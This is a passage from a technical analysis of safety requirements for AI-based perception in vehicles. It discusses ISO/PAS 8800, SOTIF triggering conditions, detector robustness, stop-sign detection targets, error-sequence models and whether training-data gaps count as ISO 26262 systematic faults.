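The resilience rate has the same weakness as local robustness, since a poor detector can have a high rate if its performance changes little under corruption. A detector that scores 0.70 on clean data and 0.49 on every corruption has a rate of 0.70. One that scores 0.40 on clean data and 0.36 on every corruption has a rate of 0.90, although it performs worse in all conditions. A requirement based on the resilience rate therefore also needs a minimum score on corrupted data.

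In tests on real adverse-weather images, the loss in detection performance depended on the type of object. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares three families of detectors, YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on clear-weather images from BDD100K and adverse-weather scenes from ACDC. Car detection remained comparatively stable in most conditions, while bus detection depended more on visibility. The study attributes the losses mainly to the size and structure of objects and to changes in lighting. A vehicle team should therefore ask for results by object class as well as by weather, because stable results for cars are weak evidence of how well a detector handles other road users.

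The comparison changes the dataset along with the weather, so part of the loss may come from different roads or cameras. Testing on clear-weather images from the new location would separate the effects. Suppose a detector scores 0.60 in clear weather at the original location, 0.50 in clear weather at the new location and 0.35 in fog there. The change of location then accounts for 0.10 of the loss and the fog for 0.15. Without the middle score, a team would attribute the whole loss of 0.25 to fog and might collect only fog images when it also needs images of the new location.

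Other experiments suggest that network design is one cause of poor robustness. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reviews earlier benchmarks of networks that turn camera images into a map seen from above. Their detection performance dropped sharply under fog, snow, low light and motion blur, by amounts that varied between architectures. Another study in the review found that dirt, raindrops and fog on the camera significantly reduced performance, and that adding lidar and radar helped. The review also notes that few researchers have systematically tested the robustness of established networks that fuse several sensors, so these results do not show how much a second sensor would help in a particular car.

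### Moving to a new place

A new city or country tests a model's generalization even in good weather. In the earlier nuScenes and Argoverse 2 example, the original tests measured how well the map-drawing models handled new images of familiar streets, which is only the first part of the generalization gap.

In Hawkins's road sign example, the images come from German roads, but the detector is for vehicles in the United Kingdom. The team removed signs that British roads do not use, and checked that the recording camera was comparable to the one in the target vehicle and produced images of the same resolution. These checks do not cover the surroundings. British traffic drives on the left, so most signs appear on the other side of the image, against different buildings and hedges.

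Hawkins notes that YOLO-type detectors, which the example uses, are known to generalize poorly in open surroundings. The training therefore includes image mix-up, which blends pairs of training images. Mix-up can make a model less dependent on particular images, but it cannot supply images of British streets that no one has recorded. To measure the detector's performance after the move, the team would have to test it on images from British roads, preferably from several towns, with separate results for each town.

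## Which AI errors matter for safety

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame has made an AI error, but the error may not change how the car behaves. In the wet-road calculation, a car at 50 km/h could still stop in time after up to 19 missed frames in a row. A safety team therefore has to separate errors that can lead to harm from errors that the rest of the vehicle compensates for.

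### Clause 6.7.3 and "contributing AI errors"

ISO/PAS 8800 covers which AI errors matter for safety in clause 6.7.3, "Error classification based on the safety impact". According to ISO's contents list, the clause starts on page 27 and is about a page long. It has the same title in the August 2024 draft. The names and definitions of the classes are in the paid text.

The free front matter of ISO/PAS 8800 narrows down what the classes can mean. The document's scope concerns undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level", so the impact of an error depends on how the vehicle responds to it. Because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, an AI team cannot determine that impact alone and has to ask the vehicle team which errors post-processing, other sensors or the driver can correct.

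Hawkins lists the design requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 in a use case for the British standards body BSI. Developers must take sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components fulfil their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors", a term that Hawkins does not define.

Since the two requirements are separate, "contributing AI error" may mean one that violates no safety requirement by itself but makes a violation more likely in combination with others. For example, a camera might place a pedestrian slightly too far away while another component slightly underestimates the car's speed. Each error could be tolerable alone, but together they could make the car brake too late. The term could also cover every component error that contributes to a failure of the AI system, including errors that could cause the failure on their own. A team should check the definition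 in the full text before adopting the narrower meaning, because that meaning requires it to analyse combinations of errors.

A component's ISO 26262 rating is a poor guide to whether its AI errors matter for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues note that safety analyses have traditionally left out components rated only "quality management", although these can contribute to SOTIF hazards. They conclude that developers must reconsider such components to comply with ISO/PAS 8800. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800, unlike ISO 26262, does not vary its methods by integrity level.

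### Three requirements for a stop sign detector

Hawkins's road sign example starts from a vehicle-level limit on the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this limit by the number of signs the car expects to pass gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect also specifies how many frames with a detection the car needs for a safe response. Hawkins derives three requirements from this analysis:

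- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The AI system must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, the expected number of signs or the required number of frames, so a reader cannot check how the 95% follows from them.

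A car travelling at a constant 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.76 seconds. At 30 frames per second, its camera records about 173 frames in that time. The car needs 31 metres to stop on the wet road, so only about the first 106 frames come early enough for it to stop within the 80 metres.

If the 95% applies to each approach, the detector may miss at most 8 of the 173 frames. Even if all 8 are in a row, the misses last about a quarter of a second, and the car travels less than 4 metres in that time. But the requirement does not specify individual approaches, so a team could calculate the percentage over all frames. A detector that finds the sign in every frame of 19 approaches and in no frame of the twentieth would then score 95% and meet the requirement, although the car may drive past one stop sign in twenty.

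Another detector with the same score might have an independent 5% chance of missing a sign in each frame. Its chance of missing it in all 106 useful frames of an approach is 0.05¹⁰⁶, or about 10⁻¹³⁸. A detector that scores 95% may therefore miss 5% of signs entirely or almost none. Real misses tend to cluster, because a sign that is faded or half hidden by a branch stays that way for much of the approach.

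Suppose the vehicle-level limit is one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car passes 200 signs in that distance. The detector can then miss at most 0.5% of signs. A detector that misses 5% meets the 95% requirement but misses ten times as many signs as the limit allows.

Counting frames also gives slow approaches more weight. The camera records about 432 frames over 80 metres at 20 km/h, but only 86 at 100 km/h. Good results in slow traffic can therefore hide misses at higher speeds, where the car has less time to react. With the half-second reaction time and wet-road braking used earlier, 80 metres is enough to stop from speeds up to about 84 km/h.

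The requirement on false detections has two possible meanings. It may require each frame without a stop sign to be free of false detections with a probability above 99%, which would still allow up to 1,080 of the 108,000 frames in an hour of video to contain a false stop sign. Or it may forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99%, which would allow any number at 98%.

Random false detections of stop signs need not be dangerous, even at 1,080 per hour. If the car brakes only after five in a row, it will make about one false stop in 90,000 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign for three seconds can produce 90 false detections in a row, and the car will brake. Hawkins suggests comparing detections with the vehicle's GPS position, which could help if a map shows where the stop signs are.

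The position limit exists because a sign detected in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong vehicles. For example, a car staying on the motorway might brake for a sign meant for vehicles taking the exit. An error across the road is therefore usually more serious than one of the same size along it, but the 1.2-metre limit is the same for both.

### Whether the refined requirements prevent a missed sign

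Hawkins turns the three requirements into two for the model. Its mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and it must be the same across all the specified conditions.

Neither requirement rules out a detector that misses one sign in twenty. In its simplest form, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found). If the detector raises no false alarms, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.95, so it scores 0.95 and passes. A detector that misses one sign in ten scores 0.90 and also passes, although it finds signs in only 90% of frames, down from the original 95%.

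The requirement to perform well across conditions helps when the missed signs share a listed condition. If they are all in heavy fog and make up half of the signs there, the score in fog is about 0.5 and the detector fails the requirement. The requirement does not help if the missed signs share something else, such as a red brick wall behind them. It also does not specify whether the team must calculate a separate score for each combination of conditions, and even a score of 0.90 in every combination allows one missed sign in ten.

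Tests can also miss position errors. With the camera described earlier, a stop sign at 78 metres is 16 pixels wide. If the software estimates distance from the width of the bounding box, a 15-pixel box gives a distance of 83 metres. The two boxes can still overlap by 88%, which a typical test would count as a good match.

Hawkins asks the team to show that any overlap that violates the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would show that the overlap limit is no stricter than necessary. To guarantee that position errors stay within 1.2 metres, the team needs to show the converse, that every larger error produces an overlap the test rejects.

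Hawkins presents the use case as one iteration of a process that a full project would repeat, so later iterations could correct these problems. A better requirement would use the number of detections needed per sign, which the architect already specifies. For a car at 50 km/h, the requirement could be that in at least 99.5% of approaches, the detector reports the sign in at least 10 of the first 106 frames. To support this figure with 95% confidence, a team needs about 600 independent approaches without a failure.

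### Error sequences and hazardous error patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima include the timing of errors in the causal model. They define an error sequence as a series of errors over time, such as the frames in which a detector misses a parked car. The sequence is hazardous if it causes hazardous vehicle behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences by their timing and size, for example "at least 19 missed frames out of 150". They describe vehicle behaviour the same way, so "at least two seconds without braking" can be a hazardous behaviour pattern.

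They derive the error patterns backwards, starting from the behaviour of the vehicle. In their main example, a car braking for a stationary vehicle works as follows:

1. They model the correct behaviour. The car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 1 m/s² and stops 5 metres behind the other vehicle after 15 seconds.
2. They interrupt the braking. During an interruption, the car speeds up again by as much as 1 m/s². Afterwards it brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s².
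3. They calculate the shortest total interruption that can lead to each impact speed, and assign the impact speeds to the severity classes of ISO 26262, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
4. They go back to the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame. Whenever the tracker loses the vehicle, the car stops braking, so the dangerous pattern for the tracker is the same as for the brakes.
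5. They go back to the detector. The tracker can bridge a few missed frames but does not add any. A collision therefore requires at least as many misses by the detector as by the tracker.

The braking formula in the model is:

a = v² / (2(d − 5))

Here v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the other vehicle. The car recalculates a continuously, so it compensates for a short interruption by braking harder later. The results for this scenario are:

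| Total time without braking | Possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Up to 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Up to 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Up to 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | Up to 15 m/s | S3 |

At ten frames per second, a collision in this model requires at least 19 missed frames among the 150 frames of the approach. More misses may still be harmless, depending on when they occur. In one calculation, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to the same 6 m/s impact as a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a faster impact. The 19-frame limit therefore classifies some harmless sequences as hazardous but no dangerous ones as safe, as long as the model is accurate.

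Large errors can also be harmless. If the car always brakes 14% less than the formula requires, it stops less than 2.5 centimetres too far forward. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is within its 5-metre margin. Halving the braking is equivalent to underestimating the car's speed by about 29%, because the required braking depends on the square of the speed.

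A speed error that is tolerable by itself still reduces the number of frames the system can safely miss. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore recalculate that number using the largest speed error they still consider normal. Such an error can contribute to a collision, in the narrower sense of Hawkins's term.

The backward calculation stops at the detector because nobody can calculate which possible images would make a neural network miss a car. Instead, a team tests how often the detector produces the hazardous pattern in each group of scenario conditions and multiplies the result by how often those conditions occur. Burton's failure rate counts individual inputs that violate a guarantee, whereas this method counts whole approaches to a car, so it distinguishes scattered misses from a long gap in detection.

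### The test with a real driving system

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method in a detailed simulator on WISE-ADS, an automated driving system that uses a neural network to detect objects in lidar data. After they adjusted the model to match the real software's reaction times and braking, it predicted that 7 missed frames at the start of the approach would be safe. If the system had already detected the other vehicle, the tracker could bridge another 9 missed frames, for a total of 16.

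They then removed the detections of the stationary vehicle for 23 to 27 frames in a row, at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames, there were no collisions. With 24, the car collided in 17% of the runs, and with 27 it collided in all of them. The model's limit of 16 missed frames was lower mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the gap, while the real software accelerated more gently.

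Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more missed frames within 56 consecutive frames, the length of a normal stop in this test. A detector that misses 16 of the 56 finds the vehicle in only 71% of frames, but the car still stops in time. The stop sign detector that never sees the twentieth sign is more dangerous, even though its average accuracy is higher, at 95%.

The limit of 24 is less certain than the limit of 16. With no collisions in 100 runs, a team can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 3%, so a cautious team would keep the lower limit or run more simulations at 23. Both limits apply only to this software, speed and scenario. The researchers inserted the misses themselves, so the experiment shows which sequences of misses are dangerous but not how often the detector produces them.

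The method also needs a system made of separate components whose outputs people can interpret. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that it does not work for systems consisting mainly of neural networks that exchange internal numerical codes, because requirements such as "19 missed frames" are difficult to write for those codes. They leave a method for such systems to future work. If a conventional component's logic is too complex for the backward calculation, engineers may have to supplement the calculation with automated simulation tests, which give fewer guarantees.

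### Where the component targets come from

A limit on missed frames still needs a permitted probability, which has to be derived from the vehicle's acceptable risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes this calculation for granted. It also criticizes ISO 21448 for suggesting that risk be broken down this way at Level 3 and above while remaining vague about the method. BMW used the paper's framework to develop its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

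The objection matters less for driver assistance, where the driver is a fallback. If a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer can show that it meets this limit with test drives of the whole car. At Level 3, the permitted failure rates are far too low to demonstrate with test drives alone, so engineers need targets for individual components.

The framework's own answer is to divide the risk among scenarios. In one example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, which happens once every 50 hours of driving. Without a reaction, the car always collides, and the collision is fatal in 10% of cases. The engineers allow this scenario a risk of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The permitted probability p that the system fails to react is then:

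p = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Demonstrating this failure rate directly would take about two million encounters without a failure. The framework instead uses three separate channels (camera, lidar and radar) and brakes when at least two of them request it. If each channel fails independently with probability q, the system fails with probability about 3q². So q can be as high as about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in roughly 2,450 encounters, which a team can realistically test.

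The result depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If dense fog blinds two of them in one encounter out of 10,000, this adds 10⁻⁴ to the system's failure probability, which is 200 times the permitted value. The framework therefore analyzes dependent failures. It also records how far away each channel detects the obstacle, not only whether it passes a threshold, because late detection can still reduce the impact speed. A simulation then varies the scenarios and errors together to estimate the remaining risk. The example's figures are illustrative. A traffic-jam function has far fewer scenarios than a city function.

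ISO intended ISO/PAS 8800 to depend on earlier work. The August 2024 draft already left hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the same division in their safety case, where ISO/PAS 8800 governs only the AI component, within limits already set at the vehicle and system levels.

The AI team's dependence on the vehicle team becomes dangerous when the AI team receives only a numerical target, such as "95% of frames". The target should come with the scenario it applies to, the permitted probability of failure in that scenario, and the sequence of errors that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Without this information, the AI team cannot tell which of its errors matter for safety.

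## How the causes map onto SOTIF triggering conditions

A gap in the specification or the training data causes an error only when a triggering condition activates it. To judge how dangerous a cause is, a safety team has to find out which conditions activate it, how often a car encounters them, and how often an error follows.

### The chain for a single element

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system usually works as intended, but the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a bend. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, and the slower vehicle on the bend is the triggering condition. Neither an empty bend nor a slow vehicle on a straight road would cause the late detection.

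ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 also uses the term to define functional insufficiencies, so explaining hazardous behaviour as the result of an insufficiency and a trigger is circular. The paper proposes starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

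The definition excludes conditions that cause only harmless errors. In the earlier braking calculation, the car could tolerate 19 missed frames in a row, so a shadow that hides a pedestrian is a triggering condition only if it does so for at least 20 frames in a row. Burton uses the term more broadly, for any input that uncovers an insufficiency in the model. An AI team that follows Burton will list more triggering conditions than a vehicle team that follows ISO 21448.

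### The probability of an error

The total probability of an error is a sum over conditions:

P(E) = Σ P(c) · P(E | c)

E is the error, here a run of misses long enough to be dangerous. P(c) is the probability of condition c, and P(E | c) is the probability of the error when c is present. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every case.

For the braking camera, suppose a team divides all encounters with pedestrians on the road into four groups:

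| Conditions | Share of encounters | Probability of a dangerous run of misses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 0.0001 | 0.000070 |
| Night, street lighting | 25% | 0.0005 | 0.000125 |
| Night, unlit road, light clothes | 4% | 0.002 | 0.000080 |
| Night, unlit road, dark clothes | 1% | 0.05 | 0.000500 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000775 |

The system fails in about one encounter in 1,290. Dark clothes on unlit roads make up 1% of the encounters but cause 65% of the failures.

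The two factors have different remedies. If more night images halve the probability in the last row to 0.025, the total falls to 0.000525. If the manufacturer instead switches the function off on unlit roads, the probability for the remaining encounters falls to about 0.0002, but the function no longer protects anyone on those roads.

A condition can activate an insufficiency without causing an error every time, and the camera still finds 95% of the people in the last row. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that a probability is needed because, although the faults in a trained detector are systematic, its input varies with camera noise and with details of appearance and weather that no description captures fully. If a condition c specified every pixel, P(E | c) would normally be 0 or 1.

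Multiplying the total by how often the car has such encounters gives the failure rate. If a car meets a pedestrian on the road once in 100 hours, the rate in the example is 7.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The sum includes only conditions that someone has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

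- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

In area 2, developers have to make hazardous behaviour less likely. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that in area 3 they have to reduce the probability of such behaviour to an acceptable level through a suitable verification and validation strategy. ISO 21448 covers tests of known hazardous scenarios in clause 10 and the search for unknown ones in clause 11.

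A scenario in which a detector misses a wild boar belongs in area 3 until a test drive or an accident reveals the problem. It then moves to area 2 and, after a successful correction, to area 1. This classification applies only to a particular version of the system, because an update to the model can make the same scenario hazardous again. A team therefore has to repeat the classification after retraining.

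If the braking camera's team had never thought about clothing and had tested only people in light clothes, it would have applied the probability of 0.002 to all encounters on unlit roads. Its calculated total would have been 0.000295, 38% of the true value. Dark clothes would have been in area 3, even though every engineer on the team had seen people wear them.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima reserve part of the permitted risk for crash-relevant conditions that the team has overlooked, and suggest estimating that part from established scenario catalogues. This helps when others have recorded a condition that the team missed, but is of little use for conditions that no catalogue includes.

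### Conditions that affect the input and conditions that lead to harm

Conditions can matter for safety without causing an error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort scenario conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they influence how a misbehaviour leads to harm. For a camera-based system that fails to brake, the sorting looks like this:

| | Influences whether the lack of braking causes harm | Does not influence it |
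|---|---|---|
| Affects the input | A stopped car in the lane ahead | The colour of that car |
| Does not affect the input | Road friction | The colour of a house behind the camera |

The three examples other than the house come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima. Triggering conditions always affect the input, but a condition can affect the input without being a trigger. For instance, the colour of the stopped car may have nothing to do with a particular miss.

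Road friction changes the consequence of an error but not its probability. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian only at 25 metres and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. On a dry road that allows braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 19 metres. On a wet road where it needs 31 metres, it hits the pedestrian, even if the detector's output is identical.

Where a condition belongs in the table depends on the sensors. Paint colour affects a camera image but has little effect on radar. The input also includes stored maps and messages from other vehicles, so an outdated map could be part of a trigger even when the camera has a clear view.

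Sorting the conditions this way lets the vehicle team first model only those that influence harm, such as the stopped car and the friction, to find out how severe a lack of braking would be. Developers then add the conditions that affect the input and look for the causes of the error.

ISO 21448 likewise distinguishes how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the car is in a scenario where the hazard can cause harm (exposure). According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, developers have to consider the statistical dependence between the two to use exposure in their argument.

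Suppose low sun blinds a camera during 2% of driving time, and the car meets a child on the road once every 100 hours. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.0002 times per hour. But children walk to school on winter mornings, when the sun is low. If 10% of the encounters happen in low sun, the rate is 0.001 per hour, five times as high.

### Which conditions reveal which insufficiency

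Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector does not list triggering conditions. The table below pairs the causes and insufficiencies with conditions that would reveal them. The pairing and the examples are illustrative and do not come from ISO.

| Kind of insufficiency | Conditions that reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Situations that the requirements omit or treat wrongly, even in perfect visibility | A wild boar on a dry road at noon |
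| Training data: missing or rare cases | Objects or combinations with few examples | A kick scooter on a rainy night |
| Training data: misleading correlation | The usual accompanying feature is absent, or appears alone | A pedestrian far from any zebra crossing |
| Model architecture | Details too fine or too varied for the network | A stop sign 80 metres away in a shrunken image |
| Generalization | Differences between the recordings and the road | A British street, for a detector trained in Germany |
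| Robustness | Small changes to an ordinary input | Sensor noise on a clear day |

Reading the table from left to right helps a team plan tests. For example, if the dataset analysis finds few kick scooters in rain, the team can test that combination. The reverse direction is less reliable because one condition, such as fog, can reveal several insufficiencies.

Putze and colleagues give the example of a car with two insufficiencies driving behind a truck with ice plates on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car does not increase its distance. If a plate then falls, the car carries out an evasive manoeuvre that its developers specified badly. This is a specification insufficiency, which better sensors would not correct.

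The car's own behaviour can be a triggering condition. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a project that sorts triggering conditions into five groups: the environment, infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle itself. Speed is an example from the last group, because a requirement to detect pedestrians from 40 metres is safe on a wet road at 50 km/h but not at 60.

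This case does not fit the rule that triggers always affect the input, since the camera doesn't measure friction. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid the conflict by first checking whether the specified vehicle behaviour is safe under all the conditions that influence harm. They then look for conditions that make components deviate from that behaviour. They can therefore find a bad vehicle-level specification without any triggering condition in their sense.

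Burton's analysis also includes poorly calibrated confidence scores, an insufficiency that is not tied to any particular road condition. A network may report such scores in any weather, and whether they matter depends mainly on how the post-processing uses them.

### Errors without a describable condition

Poor robustness is the hardest cause to map onto triggering conditions. When a detector's output flickers between frames that a person cannot tell apart, an engineer can call the specific pattern of pixel noise the trigger, but that description does not help anyone recognize the next dangerous frame.

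Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that some misses depend on an object's surroundings, on noise, or on a general appearance that is hard to describe. To prove that a condition caused a miss, a team may need a second image that differs only in that condition, and such images can be impossible to make. A team can use artificial fog to study how fog affects the error rate, but this approach may not work for every condition.

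One paper concludes that identifying triggering conditions, which ISO 21448 asks for, may be neither feasible nor necessary. Summing risk over groups of scenarios requires only the rate of dangerous error sequences in each group, not an explanation of each error. Lists of known triggers are still useful for choosing the groups.

The argument is sound as long as the test images within each group resemble those on the road. Suppose a detector misses half of all people who stand in front of a certain patterned wall, and such walls are behind 2% of pedestrians in daylight. The error probability for the daylight group is then at least 1%. A team that doesn't know about the walls can still measure this error rate if about 2% of its test images contain them. If the team recorded all its images in a town without such walls, it will measure an error rate close to zero.

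Knowing the trigger also makes more remedies possible. When the error rate is too high, Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest improving the AI component, making later components more tolerant of its errors, or excluding the conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer can exclude only conditions it can describe, such as fog. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the causal link can help engineers fix an insufficiency and strengthen the safety case, and claim only that a team can do without it.

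### Conditions of unknown frequency

A well-described condition is of limited use in the sum if nobody knows how often it occurs. In the braking camera example, the 1% share for dark clothes on unlit roads was an assumption. If the share is 0.5%, and light clothes still make up the rest of the 5% on unlit roads, the same detector's total error probability falls from 0.000775 to 0.000535. If the share is 3%, the total rises to 0.001735.

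This uncertainty also makes Burton's measured failure rate an approximation, and better data can reduce it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* notes that triggering conditions need a new type of statistics, with units, boundary values, a way to measure the true value and a source for the data. A team can count "heavy rain", for example, only after setting a threshold in millimetres per hour and finding weather records for the roads in the ODD.

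A team can also make its argument depend less on the frequencies. The total error probability is a weighted average of the groups' error probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the camera's error probability is at most 0.0005 in every group, the total is at most 0.0005, however often people wear dark clothes.

In the example, this certainty would require the detector to become 100 times better in the last group. To support the limit with 95% confidence, the team would also need about 6,000 independent, failure-free encounters in each group, including the rare ones. It takes less work to estimate the frequencies of common conditions from field data and assume a cautiously high value for the rare ones.

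None of this helps with area 3, where the team knows neither the frequency of a condition nor the error probability. Test drives of the whole car put an upper bound on the combined rate from all causes, known and unknown, but they cannot demonstrate the low rates needed for a system without a driver as a fallback. Developers therefore also search deliberately for unknown scenarios.

### The missed object as part of the trigger

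Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object as part of the triggering condition, because a detector can miss a pedestrian only if one is present. They also include other conditions that contribute to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. Similarly, the trigger in the cruise control example is the slower vehicle on the bend.

The objection to treating the pedestrian as a trigger is that the same person also turns a lack of braking into a collision. ISO 21448 treats triggers and harmful scenarios as separate contributions to risk, so a team that lists the pedestrian under both may count the pedestrian's rarity twice.

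If a car meets a pedestrian on the road 0.01 times per hour, and 1% of these pedestrians wear dark clothes on an unlit road, the trigger occurs 0.0001 times per hour. This rate already includes the chance of meeting a pedestrian. With an error probability of 0.05, dangerous misses occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A team that multiplies by the 0.01 pedestrian exposure a second time gets 5 × 10⁻⁸ and underestimates the risk by a factor of 100.

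The sorting of conditions resolves the problem. The pedestrian belongs in the cell for conditions that both affect the input and influence harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate the probability of the misbehaviour given the conditions for harm, and multiply it by the probability of those conditions:

P(misbehaviour, harm conditions) = P(misbehaviour | harm conditions) · P(harm conditions)

The first factor is conditional on the pedestrian being present, and the second factor includes the pedestrian, so the team counts the encounter once. Dark clothes and the unlit road affect only the first factor.

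False alarms are simpler in this respect because they do not require a missed object. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign can make the car brake unnecessarily, but this causes a rear-end collision only if another vehicle is following closely. If a team can show that these two conditions are roughly independent, it may multiply their probabilities.

### AI systems outside ISO 21448

The mapping assumes ISO 21448 applies. ISO places the AI-tuned engine control unit outside that standard. Its developers still have to address functional insufficiencies under ISO/PAS 8800, but ISO 21448 supplies no triggering conditions for it.

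The chain still works. Suppose a network sets the ignition timing and its training data come from altitudes up to 2,000 metres. On a mountain pass at 2,700 metres, it chooses the wrong timing and the engine loses power while the driver is overtaking. The gap in the data is the cause, and the altitude acts as the trigger, although it relates more to the engine's operation than to the traffic. The team can use the same sum, with groups for altitude, temperature and fuel quality instead of weather and clothing.

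The engine controller lacks the vehicle-level work that ISO 21448 would otherwise require, such as acceptance criteria for hazards from functional insufficiencies. The main vehicle-level standard that still applies is ISO 26262, which addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so the team has to decide whether a network that works as trained but chooses a bad ignition time is malfunctioning.

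*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines a similar case, an AI model that estimates a battery's state of charge (the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity) from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is wrong, the battery may overcharge and overheat. The study associates the most severe hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment, with estimates that are too low.

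The study treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for this system because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras, lidar or radar. This differs slightly from ISO's criterion, which is situational awareness. For example, an AI model that estimates road friction from wheel speed sensors has no complex sensors, but ISO 21448 could apply to it under ISO's wording because an automated emergency braking system may rely on the model to judge its surroundings.

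The battery model could also have an insufficiency. It was trained on only six mixed discharge cycles, and the researchers chose settings that work well at room temperature (25 °C). The study warns that inadequate data can lead to poor generalization and that data may become less valid over time. Cold weather, an aged battery or fast charging could therefore expose the insufficiency. These conditions are easier to handle than dark clothes on an unlit road, because a manufacturer can record temperature and charging current in every car and count how often each combination occurs.

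The experiments simulated faulty inputs by fixing single bits of the voltage, current or temperature values at 0 or 1, and compared the resulting estimates with those from correct data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. The experiments measured how sensitive the model is to corrupted inputs, but did not test whether six discharge cycles are enough to train it.

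Even so, in one result a low charge acted like a triggering condition, turning a fault that was present throughout the discharge into a large error. Fixing a certain bit of the voltage value at 1 had little effect until the charge fell below about 44%, because above that level the bit was already 1. Below it, the voltage, scaled to a range from 0 to 1, dropped under 0.5 and the bit should have changed to 0. The stuck bit instead multiplied the value by four, so that 0.4 became 1.6.

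Measuring how much a condition changes the input can mislead teams looking for triggers. Among the faults that fixed a bit at 0, those in the temperature value changed the input data most but the model's estimates least.

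## How the causes map onto ISO 26262 faults

In ISO 26262, a systematic fault produces failures deterministically, and only a change to the design or process removes it. A gap in the training data appears to meet both conditions.

Suppose the braking camera's dataset contains no wheelchair users at night. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so the same image gets the same low score every time, in every car with that software version. Replacing the camera or computer does not help. The misses stop only when the team changes the data or the network and trains again. The wrong voltage formula in the motor controller, a textbook systematic fault, behaves the same way.

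Some engineers use the term "systematic fault" for trained models. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* refers to "systematic faults in AI design" and describes them as subtle flaws that may only become evident under specific conditions. This reading is useful in practice because engineers have decades of experience preventing systematic faults with traceable requirements, reviews and tests.

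### The case for calling it an insufficiency

The first objection to this reading is that a "fault" is an abnormal condition and a "failure" is the end of an intended behavior. A network that runs exactly as trained is not in an abnormal condition, and a detector that never recognized wheelchair users at night cannot stop recognizing them. But this argument would also exclude the motor controller's formula, which was wrong from the first day and is undisputedly a systematic fault.

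A better argument is that the formula contradicts the sensor's data sheet, so a reviewer can point to the wrong line. In the wild boar example, the labelling team followed its instructions, the training code worked and the network reproduced its labels. No step contradicted the one before it, and the missing ability is not located in any one of the network's millions of parameters. In slides on the three vehicle standards, the safety engineering consultancy Critical Systems Labs associates ISO 26262 with whether developers have correctly implemented the specified functionality, which they have in the boar example.

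The remedy also differs. When a programmer corrects the formula, the fault is gone, and a reviewer can confirm it. If the team adds 5,000 training images of wheelchair users at night, the share the detector misses might fall from 60% to 8%. Retraining also changes the other parameters, so the detector may get worse at something else. Some of the remaining misses may be irreducible. If every miss counted as a systematic fault, every perception network would go on sale with known faults that no design change could remove.

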